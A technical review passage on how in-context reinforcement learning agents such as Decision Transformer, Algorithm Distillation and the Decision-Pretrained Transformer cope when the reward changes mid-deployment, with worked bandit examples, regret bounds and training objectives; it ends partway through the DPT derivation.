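# How sequence-model agents fail when the reward or goal changes partway through deployment

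## Agents that adapt by reading their history, and what a reward change does to them

A sequence-model agent is an AI system that picks its actions with a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) or a similar model. The model takes in a sequence of past observations, actions and rewards, called the context, and outputs the next action. Its weights stay fixed after training, so the agent can adapt to new circumstances only through the context. Adapting this way has worked surprisingly well in environments that don't change. It is less clear what happens when the reward or goal changes partway through deployment and the context still holds a long record of success under the old one.

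In Dark Room, a task used in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022), an agent moves around a grid of nine by nine squares. It starts every run at the centre and has twenty steps. At each step it sees only its own coordinates, then moves one square left, right, up or down, or stays put. One unmarked square gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends on it. Suppose this square is the bottom left corner, and the agent has walked straight there in ten runs in a row, all of which are in its context. Then the reward moves to the bottom right corner, and nobody tells the agent.

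Reinforcement learning, the study of how agents learn from reward, has standard terms for all of this. The state is the situation the agent is in, here its square, and the observation is whatever part of the state reaches the agent. A policy assigns a probability to each possible action. The reward is the number that comes back after each step, and a trajectory is the record of one stretch of behaviour in order:

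$$\tau = (o_0, a_0, r_0, o_1, a_1, r_1, \ldots)$$

The return is the sum of the rewards over a trajectory. The corner is eight moves from the centre, so in a perfect run the agent collects its first reward on the eighth step and one more on each of the remaining twelve, for a return of 13. The return-to-go is the sum of the rewards still to come from a given step. In a perfect run, it is 13 at the start and 6 when six steps are left.

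While the reward was on the left, no policy could beat the ten recorded runs. After the move, the same twenty actions earn 0. A regime is a period during which the reward and the environment's rules stay the same, and a reward switch is a change in the reward function between two regimes while everything else stays the same. The ten runs have become stale evidence, meaning context that was informative in an earlier regime and now makes decisions worse. An agent that keeps walking left because its context is full of well-rewarded walks to the left shows stale imitation. The term comes from Run and Ding's survey of such agents in changing environments, *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026). They describe its symptom as strong performance before the change and slow or no recovery afterwards, and they propose testing for it by putting old optimal demonstrations into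 the context after the change and seeing what the agent does. How often real agents fail this way is a separate, empirical question.

### Adapting with the weights fixed

Most reinforcement learning algorithms respond to a reward change by changing the model. The walk to the left corner stops paying, the algorithm adjusts the weights $\theta$, and the walk becomes less likely. This can be slow, but old experience has no special hold on the agent unless the algorithm keeps training on it. A sequence-model agent has a policy of the form

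$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t, C_t), \qquad \theta \text{ fixed},$$

which gives the probability of action $a_t$ given the current observation $o_t$ and the context $C_t$. Two copies of the agent on the same square can differ in their action probabilities only if their contexts differ. Everything the agent learns during deployment has to pass through $C_t$.

An agent of this form is said to do in-context reinforcement learning when it improves by using the rewards and experience in its context. A common hypothesis is that the model, in computing its next action, runs something like a learning algorithm over the context. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that performance characteristically improves as the context gets longer, provided the context always consists of information related to the task. After a reward switch, the agent's earlier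 experience meets this condition only in part. The ten walks to the left corner still describe the room's walls and the available moves correctly, but they are wrong about where the reward is, which is what the agent most needs to know, and adding more of them wouldn't help.

To check whether an agent adapts through context, Run and Ding suggest giving it the same observation with two different contexts and seeing whether its behaviour shifts in the direction each context supports. The harder version puts old and new evidence into a single context and tests whether the agent acts on the evidence that still holds.

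### Four kinds of agent

The oldest relevant design is *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021), a transformer trained on recorded trajectories in which each step is labelled with its return-to-go, the total reward from that step onward. The user requests a return, say 13, and the model predicts the next action from that request and the last few dozen steps. Each reward received is then subtracted from the request. Moeini and colleagues don't count this as in-context reinforcement learning, because the agent does not demonstrably improve from its own experience. Later variants, several of which *DT-JEPA* (2026) reviews, add demonstrations of the task as a prompt, and these can become outdated if the reward changes.

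To develop Algorithm Distillation, Laskin and colleagues saved the entire learning histories of ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms and trained a transformer to predict each action from the history before it. Because behaviour improves over those histories, the model learns to act somewhat better than the behaviour in its context. It needed a context of two to four episodes to learn a near-optimal way of improving.

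*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which is trained to output the best action for a given state after reading a set of interactions from the same task. In a ten-by-ten Dark Room with goals absent from training, the model earned an average return of 61.5 after reading random interactions with an average total reward of 1.1. Whenever those interactions included a step onto the goal, the model walked directly to it.

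The fourth kind is a language model with its past attempts in the prompt. In *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025), a model attempted a task, received a numerical score, and tried again with all earlier attempts and scores in its prompt. Its answers improved over the rounds on arithmetic puzzles, creative writing and simulated science experiments. How much the scores contribute is disputed, because *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) found that flipping them barely changes the improvement.

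The Decision-Pretrained Transformer walks directly to the goal, which is a strength in the experiment that Lee and colleagues ran. In the opening case this looks like a weakness, because the context contains ten arrivals at a goal that has since moved, but that is a prediction. The four designs' different training objectives probably make some of them more likely than others to copy past behavior.

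They also differ in how long the ten old runs stay in the prompt. Laskin and colleagues use a queue that holds only the most recent steps. If the queue is four runs long, it holds only the last four of the agent's ten successes when the reward moves, and none of them four runs later. Losing the old runs may not change the agent's behavior, though. If the agent spent those four runs walking left, the queue is now full of walks to the left that earned zero reward, and a model that copies whatever it reads could keep walking left. Song and colleagues keep as many attempts as the prompt can hold. Once there are more than ten attempts, Kwon and colleagues draw ten at random from all of them, so ten runs after the switch, about half of the prompt would still come from before it.

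*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (2024), which studies language models on one-step decisions, includes what is probably the most awkward rule for a changing reward. One of its variants adds an attempt to the context only if the attempt earned a positive reward. This is a sensible way to keep out bad examples when the task is fixed. In the grid example, however, the agent would discard every failed walk to the left corner, so nothing in its context would contradict the ten old successes until it happened to reach the new goal.

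### Why the reward is the cleanest thing to change

A reward switch is just one way an agent's environment can change. The dynamics, meaning the rules for how actions lead to new states, can change if a wall appears or the floor becomes slippery. The observations can change, for instance if the coordinates are mirrored. The actions can also change meaning, so that the command for "left" moves the agent right.

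Each of these changes tends to show early. On a slippery floor, the agent ends up on squares that the old runs would not have predicted. With mirrored coordinates or swapped commands, the first sideways move already looks wrong, and in the same way in both cases. The right responses differ, because the old sequence of moves still reaches the reward under mirrored coordinates but leads to the opposite corner under swapped commands. An agent that does badly here may have misread the situation in any of several ways, and we can't tell which from its score.

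When only the reward changes, the agent's first seven steps to the left match the old runs exactly, including their coordinates and rewards. The eighth differs only in its reward, which is now 0 instead of 1. The old runs still show accurately how the agent moves and how to reach any square along the route, but they no longer show what the behaviour is worth. Run and Ding therefore call reward and preference shifts the "cleanest validity test" of an agent's context. If the agent could find its way around the room before the switch, poor navigation can't explain why it fails afterwards. The failure must come from how it weighs the old rewards against the new ones, or from how it searches for the new goal.

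For Decision Transformer, the evidence of a reward change is even weaker. Its context holds returns-to-go instead of the rewards that the other designs see, so a missing reward shows up only as a return-to-go that doesn't decrease. In the example, the return-to-go is 13 before the agent reaches the left corner and still 13 afterwards, because no reward arrived.

### How the change comes to light, and whether it is permanent

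A reward switch can be easy or very hard to handle, depending on how the agent finds out about it. If an instruction or a goal marker indicates the new corner, the agent can immediately walk right and earn the full 13. Success then mostly shows that the agent follows instructions, as Run and Ding point out, but failure would be informative because it would mean that the old runs outweighed an explicit statement of the new goal.

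Without an announcement, the agent has to learn of the switch from its rewards. Even an ideal agent would begin by walking left, because that had succeeded ten times out of ten. On the eighth step it would find no reward. If it then guessed correctly and took another eight moves to cross to the other corner, it would arrive on step sixteen and finish the run with a return of 5. If the rewards came only as a total at the end of each run, the agent would wait in the wrong corner for the remaining twelve steps and earn 0, through no fault in its reasoning. So one wasted run after an unannounced switch is not a sign of stale imitation, though a third or fourth might be.

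Even then, the missing reward rules out only one square and leaves eighty. An agent that has completely stopped favoring the left corner still has to search, and its returns will be low while it does. A slow recovery can therefore come from continued reliance on old evidence or from poor exploration, and returns alone don't distinguish the two. Comparing the agent with a copy whose context was emptied at the switch helps a good deal, because the copy also has to search but has no old evidence to rely on.

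The value of old experience also depends on whether the old regime returns. If the reward has left the left corner for good, the agent loses little by dropping the ten runs. If the reward alternates between the corners, those runs will be useful again, and an agent that dropped them has to relearn what they showed. An agent that reads only its latest experience will do very well in a test with a single permanent change, and one that keeps everything can do well when old regimes return. Run and Ding argue that a fair evaluation needs one case where the agent should discard old context and another where it should recover it. They also separate abrupt changes from gradual ones, in which the reward in the left corner might shrink a little on every run and no single reward would show the agent when to leave. In their shorthand, the opening case is "reward/abrupt/partial", meaning that the reward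 changes all at once and the agent can detect the change only from its interactions.

### Failing after a switch and failing on a new task

Nearly all the early evidence that sequence-model agents adapt well comes from tests in which the agent starts with no history on a task that was not in its training data. Laskin and colleagues drew a new task for each evaluation run, began with an empty context, and kept the task fixed throughout the run, which lasted up to 1,000 episodes. Lee and colleagues tested online use, where the agent gathers its own experience, on twenty unseen goals, and also began each one with an empty set of interactions. These experiments measure how quickly an agent can work out an unfamiliar task, but not how well it adapts when its context contains outdated evidence.

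Laskin and colleagues trained an agent on bandit problems (a bandit is a row of levers with different chances of paying out) in which the odd-numbered levers were better 95% of the time, then tested it on problems where the even-numbered levers were better. The agent did nearly as well as a standard bandit algorithm, so it did overcome a reversal in which levers paid out. But its outdated preference came from training and was stored in its weights, while its context contained only new evidence against that preference. When the reward changes during deployment, the context also contains the old evidence, and at first there is far more of it than new evidence. An agent that is good at using new context to override its training may not be as good at using it to override old context.

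Run and Ding make the same distinction for benchmarks. A test that changes the task only between episodes, and clearly describes the task each time, mainly measures whether the agent can act on descriptions. A test that wipes the history when the task changes measures how fast the agent can start afresh. Stale evidence becomes a problem only when old and new experience share one context, and an agent could do well on either of those tests and still fail one that mixes the two. In the grid, if someone deletes the ten runs when the reward moves, the agent faces an ordinary Dark Room with an unknown goal, which Algorithm Distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer both handle well. If the runs stay in the context, the published Dark Room scores no longer predict what either agent will do.

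## Formal analysis: how an optimal trajectory becomes misleading evidence

After a reward switch in Dark Room, an agent has to both stop relying on the old runs and find the new goal. A two-armed bandit requires almost no searching and is small enough to work through by hand. Arm A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9, and arm B gives the same reward with probability 0.1. An agent pulls A fifty times, and then the two probabilities swap without the agent being told.

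### Fifty good pulls take fifty bad ones to undo

Suppose the agent considers only two hypotheses, "A is the good arm" and "B is the good arm". It starts with even odds and assumes that whichever is true will stay true. A payment from A is nine times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second (0.9 against 0.1), so it multiplies the odds in favour of A by 9. A failure divides them by 9. In logarithms, each payment adds ln 9 ≈ 2.20 nats (the unit of evidence that goes with natural logarithms), and each failure subtracts the same amount. Before the swap, the average gain per pull is

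$$0.9\ln 9 - 0.1\ln 9 = 0.8\ln 9 \approx 1.76 \text{ nats}.$$

Fifty pulls produce 45 payments and 5 failures on average. The difference of 40 gives $40 \ln 9 \approx 87.9$ nats of evidence for A, which puts the odds in favour of A at $9^{40}$ to 1, or about $10^{38}$ to 1.

After the swap, A pays with probability 0.1, and the same calculation gives an average loss of 1.76 nats per pull. The agent therefore needs 87.9 / 1.76 = 50 more pulls to return to even odds. By then A has paid 45 + 5 = 50 times in 100 pulls, which fits both hypotheses equally well. Each of the last 50 pulls earned 0.1 on average when B would have earned 0.9, so the agent has forgone 50 × 0.8 = 40 units. The number of extra pulls needed doesn't vary much by chance. Its variance is 18/0.8² ≈ 28 from outcomes before the swap plus 40 × 0.36/0.8³ ≈ 28 from outcomes after it, so its standard deviation is 7.5 pulls.

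More exploration wouldn't have helped the agent learn faster. A pull of B provides exactly as much evidence about the two hypotheses as a pull of A, so the delay comes entirely from the evidence already in the record. The longer that record, the longer the delay. After 500 good pulls, the agent would need about 500 bad ones and would forgo 400 units of reward.

Suppose an otherwise identical agent allows a 1% chance of a swap before every pull. This agent never puts the probability that B is now the good arm below 1%, however often A has paid. After a long run of payments, the probability settles at 1.1%. If A then starts to fail and the agent keeps pulling it, the probability changes as follows.

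| | Probability that B is the good arm, before the pull | After the pull |
|---|---|---|
| First failure | 1.1% | 9.3% |
| Second failure | 10.1% | 50.3% |
| Third failure | 50.3% | 90.1% |

Each failure multiplies the odds in favour of B by 9, with a small adjustment before the next pull for the 1% chance of a swap. The agent prefers B slightly after two failures in a row and clearly after three. Once A succeeds only one time in ten, two failures in a row take (1 + 0.9)/0.9² ≈ 2.3 pulls on average, so the agent forgoes about 1.9 units before it first tries B.

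This alertness causes false alarms, because even a good arm has a 36% chance of failing twice in a row somewhere in fifty pulls. When that happens, the agent tries B, B usually fails, and that single failure sends the agent back to A. A false alarm therefore usually wastes only one pull, or 0.8 units.

A third agent imitates its own past instead of weighing hypotheses. It stores its history in stretches of ten pulls, each labelled with the return it earned at the time, and repeats whatever it did in the stretch with the highest label. Stretches from before the change have labels of about 9 and later ones about 1, so the highest label always belongs to an old stretch. Every stretch consists of pulls of A, so the agent never tries B and forgoes 0.8 units per pull for as long as it runs. This is a caricature of imitation, but it shows that imitating outdated behavior can be worse than learning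 slowly, since the agent that assumed no change eventually recovered.

### Why old and new evidence multiply together

The first agent is a special case of a general formula. Run and Ding write the agent's belief about its task as a Bayesian posterior, the probability of each possible task given the context:

$$b_t(\xi) \;\propto\; p(\xi)\prod_{i=1}^{t} p_\xi(x_i)$$

Here ξ is a complete description of a task, including its rewards, and $p(\xi)$ is the task's probability before any evidence. The outcome $x_i$ consists of the reward and the next observation at step i, and $p_\xi(x_i)$ is the probability of that outcome under task ξ, given the action taken. The product runs over every recorded step in the context. An ideal agent weights each task's best action by how probable the task is. A trained network need not contain anything that looks like $b_t$, but if it adapts well, it must compute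 something with the same effect.

The same ξ appears in every factor of the product, so steps from before and after the swap all count as evidence about one unchanging task. The order of the steps is the only sign that anything changed, but it has no effect on the posterior. Forty-five payments followed by forty-five failures, with a few exceptions in each half, give the same posterior as a random shuffle of the hundred results.

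To keep the order, the formula has to let the task change between steps. If $K(\xi \mid \xi')$ is the probability that task ξ′ gives way to task ξ before the next step, the belief becomes

$$b_t(\xi) \;\propto\; p_\xi(x_t)\sum_{\xi'} K(\xi \mid \xi')\, b_{t-1}(\xi').$$

If K never allows a change, this reduces to the product above. With a 1% chance of a swap, it describes the second agent. That agent's odds in favour of A can't exceed 99 to 1 (4.6 nats) before any pull, so about two failures are enough to cancel them, whether it has seen fifty good pulls or five thousand. Both agents apply Bayes' rule correctly, and the first goes wrong only because it assumes that the task is fixed.

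In Dark Room, the fixed-task posterior fails differently because rewards are deterministic. One rewarded visit to the left corner rules out every other goal. The first unrewarded visit rules out the left corner too, leaving no hypothesis. The formula then gives zero divided by zero, so we can't use it to predict what a network trained to approximate it will do.

### When a piece of context has negative value

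For the agent that assumes no change, the fifty old pulls start out useful and become harmful. Run and Ding measure this with the marginal value of a context item $c_i$, which is the agent's expected performance with the item minus its expected performance without it:

$$\nu_t(c_i) = V_t(C_t) - V_t(C_t \text{ without } c_i)$$

$V_t(C)$ is the agent's expected reward in the current environment when it acts on context C. We treat the fifty old pulls as a single item and count only the reward from the next pull. Just before the swap, the agent picks A with the item and earns 0.9. With an empty context, it would pick at random and earn 0.5, so the item is worth +0.4. Just after the swap, the same choice earns 0.1, and the item is worth −0.4. Twenty pulls later, the agent has seen about 18 new failures and 2 new payments. With the item in context, A's payments still outnumber its failures by 24,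 so the agent picks A and earns 0.1. Without the item, the agent would have moved to B and would earn 0.9, so the item's value has dropped to −0.8. After about fifty new pulls, the agent chooses B either way, and the value returns to zero.

The definition has a weakness if each pull counts as its own item. With a lead of 24, removing any one old payment leaves a lead of 23, and the agent still picks A. Each item therefore has a value of exactly zero, even though the items together deprive the agent of most of its reward. A search that deletes one record at a time could miss stale evidence completely, so it makes sense to delete records in groups as well.

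Neither an item's age nor its return determines whether it helps the agent. Five of the fifty old pulls produced no reward, yet they push the agent towards B, which is now the right arm. After the swap, A still produces a reward one time in ten, and those recent rewards push the agent towards the wrong arm. If the arms swap back, the 45 old rewards become good evidence again. A rule that keeps the newest or highest-reward items will therefore fail in some of these cases, so Run and Ding define validity by an item's effect on decisions.

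Validity therefore depends on the agent as well as the record. After a few new failures, the same fifty pulls have a value of about zero for the agent that allows for swaps, because it picks B with or without them. Only an evaluator can compute this value, since it depends on the arms' current rewards, and an agent that knew those wouldn't need the context.

### Measuring the loss against a best arm that moves

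The usual measure of failure in bandit research is regret, the reward an agent forgoes compared with some standard of good play. The choice of standard matters a lot here. Over the hundred pulls of the example, always pulling A earns 45 + 5 = 50 units on average, and always pulling B earns 5 + 45 = 50. An agent that never leaves A therefore has zero regret against the best fixed arm. Against a player who always pulls whichever arm is better at the time, and who earns 90, its regret is 40. The second measure is dynamic regret. Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, define it as

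$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\mu_t(*) - \mu_t(I_t)\big)\right],$$

where $\mu_t(*)$ is the mean reward of the best arm at step t and $\mu_t(I_t)$ is that of the arm the agent pulled.

How much dynamic regret is unavoidable depends on how much the environment changes. One measure of change is the number of breakpoints, the moments at which rewards change. Another is the variation budget, which sums the largest change in any arm's mean at each step. The swap in the example has one breakpoint and a variation budget of 0.8. If the arms exchanged their probabilities gradually, by 0.008 per pull over a hundred pulls, the budget would still be 0.8, but there would be a hundred breakpoints. The variation budget is therefore the natural measure for gradual drift, and the number of breakpoints is the natural measure for sudden switches.

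Garivier and Moulines prove two lower bounds for sudden switches. With breakpoints, no policy can keep its regret below the order of √T over T pulls, whereas the best policies achieve the order of log T on a fixed bandit. The second bound is more troubling for agents that researchers tune on fixed tasks: a policy that achieves log T on a fixed bandit must have regret of at least order T/log T once there are breakpoints. Such a policy can pull an inferior arm only about log T times on the fixed bandit, so there is some stretch of roughly T/log T pulls in which it hardly tries that arm. If the arm becomes the best one at the start of that stretch, the policy has almost no chance to notice. The swap in the example is easier to detect because A starts to fail. If A had kept yielding the same reward and B had simply become better, the agent would have seen no sign of the change.

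This bound applies to any policy, including a transformer with fixed weights. It concerns worst cases over long horizons and doesn't predict what happens after one switch in a short test. But it does mean that a policy that learns fixed bandits almost perfectly gives up some ability to notice change, and most early tests of in-context reinforcement learning reward that kind of learning.

### Forgetting by age, or detecting the change

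The simplest remedy is to forget old observations, and Garivier and Moulines analyse two versions of UCB that do this. UCB is a standard bandit algorithm that pulls the arm with the highest sum of average reward and uncertainty bonus. Sliding-window UCB computes both terms from only the last τ pulls. Discounted UCB uses all pulls but multiplies the weight of each by a factor λ below 1 at every later step.

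With a window of 20 pulls, the agent with two fixed hypotheses has a lead for A of at most about 16 payments. After the swap, each new pull replaces an old one, and the lead shrinks by 1.6 payments on average. It reaches zero after 10 pulls, so the agent loses 8 units instead of 40. A discount of λ = 0.95 has a similar memory, since 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. The lead at the swap is 0.8 × (1 − 0.95⁵⁰)/0.05 ≈ 14.8. After n more pulls, it is 14.8 × 0.95ⁿ − 16 × (1 − 0.95ⁿ), which reaches zero at about 13 pulls, for a loss of about 10 units. The window does slightly better here. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) reports that it also did slightly better in Garivier and Moulines's experiments, and that both methods clearly beat ordinary UCB on the changing problems they tried.

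A shorter memory reacts faster but wastes reward when nothing changes. With a window of one pull, the agent leaves an arm after every failure. In a stable regime it then spends a tenth of its time on the bad arm and loses 0.08 units per pull indefinitely. For discounted UCB, the upper bound on the number of pulls of an inferior arm shows both costs. With $\Upsilon_T$ breakpoints in T pulls, and constants left out, it is

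$$\left(T(1-\lambda) + \frac{\Upsilon_T}{1-\lambda}\right)\log\frac{1}{1-\lambda}.$$

The first term is the regret from discarding good evidence, and the second is the regret from reacting late to each change. They balance when 1 − λ is about $\sqrt{\Upsilon_T/T}$. With one swap per hundred pulls, that gives a memory of about ten pulls. This choice brings the regret within a logarithmic factor of the lower bound, but it requires knowing roughly how many changes will occur.

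Change-point detection discards old data only when there is evidence of a change. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) tracks the run length, the time since the last change, which either grows by one or drops to zero at each step. The algorithm keeps a probability for every possible run length and updates each one with two factors, which *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) calls the switching rate and the reward likelihood. It then averages the predictions for all the run lengths, weighted by their probabilities.

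Suppose this algorithm tracks arm A, with a uniform prior over the arm's success rate in any new regime and an estimate of 0.9 for the current one. If the current run has continued, the probability of three failures in a row is 0.1³ = 0.001. If a new run began just before them, the probabilities of the three failures are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, for a product of 1/4. The failures are therefore 250 times more likely under a new run, which is enough to make a change more likely than not despite its prior probability of 1%. After two failures the ratio was only 33, which was too low. This agent therefore needs about one more failure to detect the change than the agent whose prior allowed only a swap of the arms. It also needs more memory as the list of possible run lengths grows by one at every step, so in practice the algorithm drops the improbable ones.

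### The price of forgetting when an old regime returns

With only two arms, an agent that forgets the first regime loses little reward when that regime returns, because after giving up on one arm it has only one other to try. With ten arms it loses more. Suppose one arm gives a reward with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.1, and the good arm alternates between the first and the second. An agent that discards everything at each change has to search the nine remaining arms, and tries four wrong ones on average before it finds the right one. Even if a single failure were enough to reject an arm, the agent would lose 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 units of reward at every change. An agent that had kept a record of both regimes could go straight to the right arm.

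Run and Ding call this failure over-forgetting. The agent recovers quickly after the first change but slowly when the old regime returns. Standard regret bounds don't reflect whether an agent avoids this failure, because both the number of changes and the variation budget treat a return to familiar rewards as one more change, just like a move to entirely new ones. Run and Ding list as an open question whether remembering old regimes has a provable advantage over relying on recent evidence.

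### Theory for transformers

A transformer could in principle carry out any of these methods inside its forward pass. Theorists have asked separately whether it can represent them and whether training would produce them, and have reached quite different answers to the two questions.

Qin, Jiang and Zhu (2026), in *Learning to Adapt*, study forgetting by age. Their model reads pairs of inputs and outputs and predicts the output for a new input, while the rule that connects them drifts:

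$$y_i = \langle w_i, x_i\rangle, \qquad w_i = \gamma w_{i-1} + e_i,$$

where $w_i$ holds the current rule's coefficients and $e_i$ is random noise. The model uses gated linear attention, which keeps a running summary of the context and multiplies it by a forgetting factor λ each time it adds an example. At λ = 0.9, an example that is fifty steps old keeps 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5% of its weight. At λ = 1 this becomes ordinary linear attention, where age makes no difference, much as in the fixed-task posterior.

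Qin and colleagues prove that an idealised form of gradient descent brings the attention weights to a global minimum of the training loss. The proof covers a single layer, Gaussian inputs and noise, unlimited training prompts and a particular kind of starting point, although random starting points also worked in their experiments. For a drifting rule, they use some further approximations and find that the error is lowest at a λ below 1. In their experiments, the error also depended on how well λ suited the drift.

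The paper describes the gate as a "learnable recency bias", but in the theorems λ is a constant that the researchers set, and training adjusts only the other weights. The theorems therefore show that forgetting helps when the target drifts and that the other weights can learn to work with a given rate of forgetting, but not that training would find the rate. A constant λ also forgets as quickly in a stable regime as after a sudden switch. Gates that respond to the data, which the original version of this attention has, could do better, but the theorems don't cover them. The setting also has no actions or rewards. The model sees the same examples whatever it predicts, so it can't get stuck the way an agent that pulls only A can.

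Chen, Ito and Imaizumi (2025), in *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, do treat decisions. They show that a transformer can imitate an expert built from two parts: a scheduler that runs a learning algorithm on windows of many different lengths, and a test that wipes the algorithm's memory when rewards change significantly. With J − 1 changes of total size Δ in T rounds, the resulting transformer has a dynamic regret of order

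$$\min\left\{\sqrt{JT},\ \Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3} + \sqrt{T}\right\},$$

up to logarithmic factors. They credit this rate, which is the best possible, to a 2014 bandit paper by Besbes, Gur and Zeevi. If the two arms swap once, halfway through 10,000 pulls, √(JT) is about 141, while the agent that assumes no change forgoes about 4,000 units. The constants missing from the first number mean that only the difference in scale counts.

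The guarantee holds if the base algorithm performs well while little has changed, a transformer can approximate it with an error of at most T⁻³, and training finds the exact best fit to the expert's actions among the allowed weights. It also requires at least T³ log T training trajectories, times an unspecified constant. For 1,000 rounds, T³ log T is about 6.9 billion. Chen and colleagues argue that modern language models readily meet such conditions, but their 1,000-round experiment used 100,000 training samples, so the theorem probably doesn't cover it.

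The experiments are still encouraging. A 16-layer GPT-2 model matched and sometimes beat standard bandit algorithms, including versions with the expert's windows and restarts. In the milder test, rewards jumped to a higher level for two periods of fifty rounds, which apparently left the best action unchanged, so old evidence about which action to choose would still have been correct. The harder test multiplied every reward by a cosine wave, so the best action became the worst and then the best again while the old evidence remained in the context. At the faster of the two test frequencies, this happened every 20 rounds. However, the model had trained on 100,000 samples at each of four other frequencies, and the wave always began at the same point in its cycle. The model may have learned the rhythm without learning to detect a reversal, and we can't tell from these results how it would handle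 a single switch at an unpredictable time.

### What training produces

A proof that suitable weights exist is weak evidence that training will find them. Chen and colleagues build on constructions by Lin, Bai and Mei (2024) for transformers that run bandit algorithms on fixed tasks. In *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025) object that those constructions are overly complicated and that there is no evidence training can reach them. They take a simpler case, where the network only predicts how much reward a fixed policy will earn. They prove that one of the global minima of the training loss makes the network carry out temporal difference learning, a standard method that corrects each prediction using the next reward and the next prediction. In their experiments, ordinary training did find such weights. But the network chooses no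 actions, and the task is fixed, so old evidence never becomes wrong.

None of these results covers a trained agent whose context mixes two regimes. Run and Ding sketch a theorem that might, which would bound dynamic regret by the sum of three terms: changes in the environment, mistakes in selecting and using context, and the limits of the frozen model. They describe this as a target for future work, not a theorem. Stale imitation would fall under the second term if the wrong evidence reached the model, and under the third if the model gave that evidence too much weight.

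Existing theory shows that a model's regret depends heavily on what it learns to imitate. The expert that Chen and colleagues use restarts when rewards change, and their transformer inherits its low regret. They compare it with a transformer that imitates LinUCB, a bandit algorithm that assumes fixed rewards. When rewards change, the dynamic regret of both LinUCB and its imitator can grow linearly with the number of rounds.

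## What imitation training teaches a model about old evidence

Like the transformer that imitates LinUCB, Decision Transformer, Algorithm Distillation and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer learn by imitation, but each has a different target. When actions are discrete, all three minimise a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a^{\text{target}} \mid o, C)\right],$$

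which is small when the model gives the target action a high probability. Suppose that in Dark Room a model gives 96% to moving left and 1% to each of the other four actions. If the target is "left", the loss is −ln 0.96 ≈ 0.04. If the target is "right", it is −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6. What a model learns about old evidence depends on which training windows (the stretches of experience it reads during training) ever produce the larger number.

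### Decision Transformer keeps the old reward in its weights

A training window for Decision Transformer is K consecutive steps from one recorded trajectory, with K = 30 in most of the Atari experiments. Chen and colleagues train the model to predict the recorded action from the returns-to-go $\hat R$, states and actions in the window:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid \hat R_{t-K+1}, s_{t-K+1}, a_{t-K+1}, \ldots, \hat R_t, s_t)\right]$$

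The model is trained to predict whatever the recorded agent did, good or bad, so it learns which actions went with which returns under the reward that applied during recording. *A Minimalist Prompt for Zero-Shot Policy Learning* (2024) describes a falling return-to-go as a kind of distance to the target state, measured by the reward function. After a reward switch, a model with fixed weights still treats return-to-go as the distance to the old target state.

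Chen and colleagues compared Decision Transformer with plain imitation of only the highest-return part of the dataset. It was competitive with the best of these imitators in most environments. On one dataset from a simulated hopping robot, for example, it scored 67.6, against 65.9 for imitating the top 10%. Asking for a high return thus works much like selecting the most successful trajectories, and the old reward determines which ones those are.

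In the opening example, the missing reward also creates a request that the model can't have seen in training. After eight steps without reward, the return-to-go is still 13, but only twelve steps are left, so the agent can earn at most 12. Lee and colleagues point out that there is little reason to expect meaningful behaviour from Decision Transformer when the requested return is higher than any in its training data. The training loss therefore doesn't determine whether the agent waits in the corner or leaves it. This conclusion assumes that the model responds to return-to-go labels, which relabelling tests can check.

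### Algorithm Distillation copies a learner at work on one task

Laskin and colleagues also train on recorded actions, but their windows cover several episodes of a learner's history. With $h_{t-1}^{(n)}$ for the history so far on task n, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AD}} = -\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \log P_\theta\left(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)}, o_t^{(n)}\right).$$

The model trains on random slices of these histories. *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL* (2025) says in-context learning emerges only if the slices span multiple episodes. Laskin and colleagues draw one task for each run of the source algorithm and keep it until the algorithm converges, so every slice shows a learner getting better at a task that stays the same. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (2025) and *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm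 Distillation* (2026) describe collecting histories the same way.

The target is the learner's next action, which early in training is often neither the best action nor a repeat of its best run. Laskin and colleagues also trained a comparison model the same way, but only on expert trajectories. Every episode in that data succeeds, so repeating the previous episode is nearly always the right prediction, and the rewards add little information. They then filled both models' contexts with runs from partly trained policies. The expert-trained model improved slightly on those runs and then plateaued, while Algorithm Distillation kept improving until it was nearly optimal.

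All of these runs came from the same task the models were then tested on. Still, a model that keeps performing at whatever level its context shows seems very likely to show stale imitation. Algorithm Distillation at least learns from examples in which behaviour changes.

### The Decision-Pretrained Transformer assumes one task

The Decision-Pretrained Transformer has the correct answer as its target. For each training example, Lee and colleagues draw a task τ, a dataset D of interactions in that task and, separately, a query state. They then look up the optimal action a* for that state in τ. The loss is

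$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log M_\theta\left(a^\star \mid s_{\text{query}}, D_j\right),$$

where $D_j$ contains the first j interactions. Copying the behaviour in D is costly whenever that behaviour is poor, so this model has a reason to use the rewards.

The best possible prediction averages the optimal actions of all tasks, weighted by how probable each task is given the data:

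$$M(a \mid s, D) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid D)\, \pi^\star_\tau(a \mid s)$$

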